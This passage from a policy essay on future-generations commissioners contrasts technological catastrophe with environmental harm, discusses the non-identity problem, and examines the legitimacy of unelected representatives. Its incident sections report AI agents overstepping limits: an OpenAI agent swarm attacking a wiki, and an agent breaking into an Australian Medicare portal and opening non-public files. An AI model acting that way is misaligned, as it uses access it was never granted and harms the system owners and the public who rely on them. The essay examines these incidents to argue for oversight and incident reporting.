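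Futures researchers deserve similar scrutiny. SOIF studies foresight, sells it to governments, advises parliamentarians and campaigns for new institutions to practise it. It involves a wider range of people in its work, but someone still chooses whom to invite and which scenarios to show them. A parliamentary committee could ask both existential-risk and futures researchers to disclose who funds them, how they define a catastrophe and which values their advice depends on.

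## How technological catastrophe differs from environmental harm

Most officials who speak for future generations have worked mainly on rivers, forests, noise and planning. An engineered pandemic or an AI system that nobody can control differs from those problems in six main ways. Each difference makes it harder for officials to do some of their four jobs, which are hearing complaints, advising, scrutinising bills, and delaying or blocking decisions. The differences are largest when dangerous technology is compared with local pollution, and much smaller when it is compared with climate change or nuclear waste.

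### Sudden damage without a precedent

A factory usually poisons a river over several years. Anglers find dead fish, someone complains, and an official who stops the discharge in the third year still prevents much of the harm. An escaped virus allows far less time. If infections doubled every week, one case would become about a thousand in ten weeks and a million in twenty. Sudden harm most undermines investigations that start from complaints, which are the main work of Hungary's ombudsman. It also makes blocking an activity harder to justify, because an official has to act before any damage appears.

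Environmental harm can be sudden too. The climate has tipping points, thresholds beyond which a change such as the loss of an ice sheet continues even if emissions stop. Boyd and Wilson list unexpected climate feedbacks, along with biological attacks and rapid advances in AI, among the existential catastrophes that could happen unexpectedly soon. Technological harm can also be gradual. Boyd and Wilson count "creeping totalitarianism" among global catastrophic risks, and people could hand over control to AI systems just as gradually. Complaints might give useful warning of such a handover. Nuclear waste comes from advanced technology and stays dangerous for many thousands of years, but a leak from a buried store would probably be slow enough for inspectors to measure.

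The lack of earlier cases mainly affects advice and the scrutiny of bills, since both depend on estimates. An adviser on water pollution can compare rivers before and after a new rule, but nobody can make such a comparison for human extinction. A clean safety record is also weaker evidence than it looks, because a technology with a 1 per cent yearly risk of catastrophe would more likely than not go 50 years without one. By then, most officials would probably call it safe.

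Boyd and Wilson want specialists to make quantitative estimates where society cannot learn from experience. They think national risk registers, which usually rely on historical data, may leave out almost all of the risk, because the worst possible events are so much larger than anything on record. They also suggest planning for harmful conditions, such as a long power failure or a sky too dark for crops, whatever their cause. Such planning needs no precedent but, like Finland's scenarios, it favours preparation over prevention.

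Climate scientists also have to predict a degree of warming that no civilisation has experienced, though they can test their physics against past climates. Governments may fail to prepare even when there is a precedent. After the SARS outbreak, experts called coronavirus pandemics a "time bomb". Boyd and Wilson describe Covid-19 as a "black elephant", a catastrophe that experts widely predicted and others ignored.

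### Evidence inside the company

Neighbours can test a polluted river, but the best evidence about an AI model's behaviour is in its developer's logs. This affects all four jobs, because nobody can complain about an incident, advise on it, draft a law in response or stop it from happening again without knowing that it happened.

Employees who know about a harmful incident may not disclose it. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI confirmed in September 2026 that a swarm of its AI agents had attacked a wiki, but only after Reuters had reported the attack. AI agents are systems that carry out tasks on their own using software tools. Unnamed employees told Reuters that they had known for weeks and that executives had pressured them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone. It also argued that the industry had no standard for disclosing such incidents; if so, a law could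 set one.

Evidence of environmental harm can also be hard to obtain. At Tokaj, the Hungarian investigators found their best evidence in the authorities' files, but anyone living near the planned power plant could have foreseen the truck traffic it would bring.

### An agent on an Australian health portal

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent that was researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and opened non-public files. The incident was not a catastrophe, as OpenAI said the agent had reached aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and found no evidence that it had seen patient records. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, called the impact "relatively minor". The incident is useful here because its dates are unusually well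 documented.

In November the government released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages, which Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* arranges into a timeline. Some accounts date the breach to 18 June because it was still the 18th in the United States when it happened.

| Date in Australia | What happened | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal | 0 |
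| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident while reviewing old agent runs | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, at an address for tip-offs from the public | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's staff find the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm the weakness and take the portal offline | 88 |
| 19 September | The Prime Minister's office and the AI Safety Institute hear of it | 92 |
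| 24 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese tells the public | 97 |
| 6 October | A parliamentary committee questions OpenAI | 109 |

OpenAI had not noticed for up to 54 of the 92 days before the Prime Minister's office heard. The company then knew for at least 29 days before the government did, and the information took another nine days to reach the Prime Minister's office from elsewhere in the government.

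An ombudsman who relied on complaints could not have acted until someone complained about the breach. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that the government's own systems had missed it and that Albanese wanted investigators to find out why. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, later agreed that the breach might never have come to light without the company's email. So until 10 September, the only likely complainant was an OpenAI employee. Members of the public could have complained from 24 September, nine days after the portal went offline. An ombudsman could still have investigated why the agency took so long to tell ministers, which might have sped up the response to the next incident.

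A commissioner with powers like those in Wales could have acted before June, but only on the government's part of the problem. The portal was an old system, and the minister did not ask for its data to be moved to a better-protected site until after the breach. A commissioner who had asked agencies how they would cope with a hostile or misdirected AI agent might have found the weak portal first, but could not have made OpenAI answer questions about its agents.

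A right to receive companies' incident reports would have helped. If the laws in Illinois and California had covered such a minor incident, a 72-hour deadline like Illinois's would have brought a report by 15 August, counting from 12 August, and a 15-day deadline like California's would have brought one by 27 August. Neither deadline would have shortened the 54 days before OpenAI noticed. An independent audit like those Illinois will require might have found that the company was checking its logs too slowly, if its own safety framework had promised faster checks. Kwon told the committee that OpenAI now monitors models in real time during tests and that it reported a later hack to the New South Wales government within 48 hours, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. Better monitoring made that quick report possible, so a law that only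 sets a reporting deadline would leave much of the problem unsolved.

The parliamentary committee on AI questioned OpenAI 12 days after the public announcement. It obtained an apology, an explanation and the company's support for compulsory disclosure. Kwon said his colleagues had contacted technical staff instead of ministers because they considered the breach a technical matter. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, declined to appear. TechRepublic's *Australia Views OpenAI, Meta, and Google LLMs as High Risk* reports that an earlier Senate committee had complained of "disappointing avoidance" of its questions about large AI models. A committee could have asked in May how companies supervised their agents, and a good answer might have led OpenAI to check sooner, but the committee could not have known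 about this breach until someone told it.

In November Albanese presented 18 recommendations from a review of the incident. According to Știrile ProTV's *Premierul Australiei vrea sancțiuni penale pentru companiile de IA care încalcă regulile*, they include compulsory reporting of AI incidents within fixed periods and a possible criminal offence for companies that don't take reasonable steps to prevent their models from causing harm. The government will also set up an AI safety regulator, according to The Queenslander's *AI safety watchdog to be set up after Medicare breach* (2026). The regulator could share companies' incident reports with a commissioner if the law allowed it.

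### Speed and borders

AI changes within months, so advisers and people who scrutinise bills struggle to keep up. In June 2026 the cyber security agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, warned that assumptions about cyber risk can become outdated "in months, not years" (Australian Signals Directorate's *Five Eyes cyber security agencies statement* (2026)). But Wales publishes its Future Trends Report only once in each Senedd term, and the next American assessment of catastrophic risk is not due until 2033.

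Australia's AI policy changed so quickly that an adviser who had spent the year studying the original national plan would have had to start again. IDM's *AI Safety Takes Backseat in National Plan* reports that the plan dropped an earlier proposal for compulsory rules on high-risk AI and created an AI Safety Institute with A$30 million and no statutory powers. The institute opened in early 2026. By November the government was planning a regulator and "significant penalties", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

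Speed also changes the value of a power to delay. Six months of testing could reveal a good deal about a new AI model, whereas engineers may learn little from a six-month delay to a dam. The delay would also set the AI developer back more than the dam builder, because its competitors would keep working. High-security laboratories differ less from environmental projects, because they take years to plan and build, which gives an official time to examine them.

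Complaints and blocking powers lose the most force when a risk comes from outside the country. In the Medicare case, Australian officials had to arrange a call with OpenAI's security team in San Francisco. When Derek Walker called for a pause on new data centres in Wales, he could hope to influence only the part of the AI industry that wanted to build there.

Climate change, like a technological catastrophe, can harm a country from outside its borders, since most of the carbon dioxide that warms Wales comes from other countries. Environmental and technological harms can each be local or global, so climate treaties are a better model for governing dangerous technology than rules on river pollution. Compliance would be harder to check, though, because analysts can estimate a country's emissions from the fuel it burns but have no comparable way to estimate how much secret work it does on viruses.

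### Benefits that later people would also lose

When an official blocks a polluting factory, people alive now bear most of the burden and later people get a cleaner river. Blocking medical research is different because later people might lose a cure. Boyd and Wilson point out that technology both creates many catastrophic risks and provides the solution to them. A representative scrutinising or seeking to block a bill on virus research will therefore find that future generations have interests both for and against the bill.

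Distant generations lose less from a delay in a useful technology than from a permanent ban. For someone born in 2200, a vaccine that arrives in 2050 is nearly as good as one that arrives in 2040, but a ban could deprive that person of it. Much of the harm from the delay would fall on people born in the 2030s. A representative of distant generations should therefore usually prefer a temporary halt, such as Dennis Thompson's "suspensive interventions", as long as researchers use the time to make the technology safer.

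Environmental decisions can involve the same conflict. A nuclear power station helps later generations by supplying electricity with low carbon emissions, but it also leaves them waste to guard. An office that has weighed both effects honestly already has some practice with this kind of trade-off.

### If extinction leaves nobody to wrong

Environmental damage leaves people behind to suffer from it. Extinction does not, and some critics conclude that a representative of future generations has no business with it. Their argument goes like this:

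1. A representative of future generations exists to stop present people from wronging later ones.
2. An act wrongs someone only if it leaves that person worse off than they would otherwise have been.
3. If humanity died out, the people who would have been born afterwards would never exist.
4. Someone who never exists cannot be worse off than they would otherwise have been.
5. Extinction therefore wrongs none of those people, so the representative has nobody to speak for when the danger is extinction.

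Even if every premise is true, the conclusion is too broad, because the argument applies only to people who would have been born after the catastrophe. Extinction would also kill people alive at the time, many of whom have not been born yet. António Guterres's estimate of 10.9 billion births this century implies nearly 140 million a year, so extinction in 2046 would kill most of the roughly 2.7 billion people born in the 20 years before it. Those people belong to future generations today, and dying would leave them worse off.

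The non-identity problem makes the second premise difficult even for catastrophes with survivors. The philosopher Derek Parfit, who made the problem famous in the 1980s, used an example much like this one. A government chooses between two energy policies, and the cheaper one buries nuclear waste in an unsafe place. The choice affects where people work, whom they meet and when they have children. A child conceived even a month later would come from a different egg and sperm and be a different person. If the government chooses the cheaper policy, then after 300 years probably nobody alive would have existed under the safer one.

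Suppose a government chooses a cheap policy for handling waste over a safer one, and the waste later leaks and kills thousands of people at the age of 40. They had good lives until then, and under the safer policy they would never have been born, so the cheap policy did not leave them worse off. On the premise that a policy wrongs only the people it leaves worse off, it wronged nobody, though most people would say the government did something seriously wrong. By the same reasoning, a government that relaxed its laboratory rules today and so caused a pandemic in 2150 would have wronged nobody. The non-identity problem therefore applies to both technological catastrophe and environmental harm, and anyone who accepts the premise would have to give up much of the case for existing environmental commissioners too.

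One reply is that an outcome can have less impersonal value than another, meaning that it is worse without being worse for any particular person. A representative could then have reasons to act besides preventing wrongs to individuals, so the first premise would be false. On this view, the leak is bad because the government could have brought about a future in which people lived longer, and extinction is bad because it prevents a vast number of good lives. Boyd and Wilson mention the related point that intelligent life on Earth may have immense value if there is none elsewhere.

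This reply deals with both problems but raises two others. If every additional good life makes the world better, an enormous population whose lives are barely worth living could be better than a smaller one that flourishes. Parfit called this the repugnant conclusion, and many voters would reject it. An official who relied on impersonal value would also be defending a theory about what makes the world better, which is quite different from representing anyone.

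Trusteeship also conflicts with the first premise. Grandparents can leave money in trust for grandchildren not yet born, and a trustee who gambles it away has failed in his duty before any of them exists. That duty does not depend on which grandchildren are eventually born, so the non-identity problem does not arise. Extinction is harder to account for, because if no grandchild is ever born, nobody is deprived of the money. Thompson's version fits this case better, since his trustees protect a democratic process that extinction would end, but a critic can still ask why the process matters if nobody is left to take part in it.

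A third reply rejects the second premise by arguing that people have duties to whoever will exist. A builder who puts up an unsafe school wrongs the children it later injures, including any born after he finished it. He owes a safe building to whichever children attend, and he breaches that duty even if a particular child would not have been born without the school. This is probably the easiest reply to write into law, because a statute can require a minimum standard of safety without naming anyone. It covers the nuclear waste and the pandemic of 2150, but not the people whom extinction would prevent from being born, because the duty is owed only to people who will exist.

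Impersonal value is therefore the only one of the three replies that fully explains why the loss of all later generations matters. A representative seldom needs to appeal to it, because preventing extinction in the next few decades would save billions of people who are alive or soon will be. This reply matters more for refuges, which would mainly benefit people born after a catastrophe. Parliament could order an official to promote refuges without settling the philosophical question, just as it protects ancient monuments without deciding who would be wronged by their loss.

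### Nobody chose the representative

Even a representative with a clear duty to future generations faces the objection that future people never authorised anyone to speak for them. Environmental commissioners face the same objection, but it is more serious with powerful technology, because a mistaken veto might delay a medicine that later people would have wanted.

The Foundation for Democracy and Sustainable Development replies that such offices get their authority from laws passed by elected parliaments. This makes the offices lawful, and parliament can change the law if it dislikes the results. But the authority comes entirely from the living, so the official is a trustee, not a spokesperson chosen by future people.

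The foundation's second reply is that democracy has always needed independent oversight as well as elections. It draws on the French political philosopher Pierre Rosanvallon, who points to the overseers and auditors of classical Athens, some of them chosen by lot. He argues that democracies stay healthy through "organized distrust", and that people came to treat elections as the whole of democracy only in modern times. On this account, the official checks whether politicians neglect the future and does not need a mandate from future voters to do so. The argument supports powers to investigate, publish and demand answers better than it supports a veto, because a veto goes beyond oversight.

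The foundation's third reply is to involve randomly chosen citizens. It thinks Israel's commission depended too much on one commissioner's personality, so the commission lost favour when the administration changed. The foundation cites as a model the Citizens Council that advised Britain's health-care standards body on values. Participation would make the office accountable and bring in a wider range of views, which the foundation considers important because future generations will disagree among themselves and some will bear more of the burden than others.

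People born in 2040 might want an experimental treatment quickly and accept some danger to get it, while people born in 2300 would gain little from the speed and could lose everything. The two groups are unlikely to disagree about extinction itself, so authorisation matters most when an official representing them has to decide how much benefit to give up for a small reduction in risk. A citizens' panel could decide what yearly chance of a laboratory pandemic is tolerable, and an official with access to confidential files could judge whether a particular laboratory exceeds it. People alive today would still set the limit, but they would do so openly, and later citizens could lower it.
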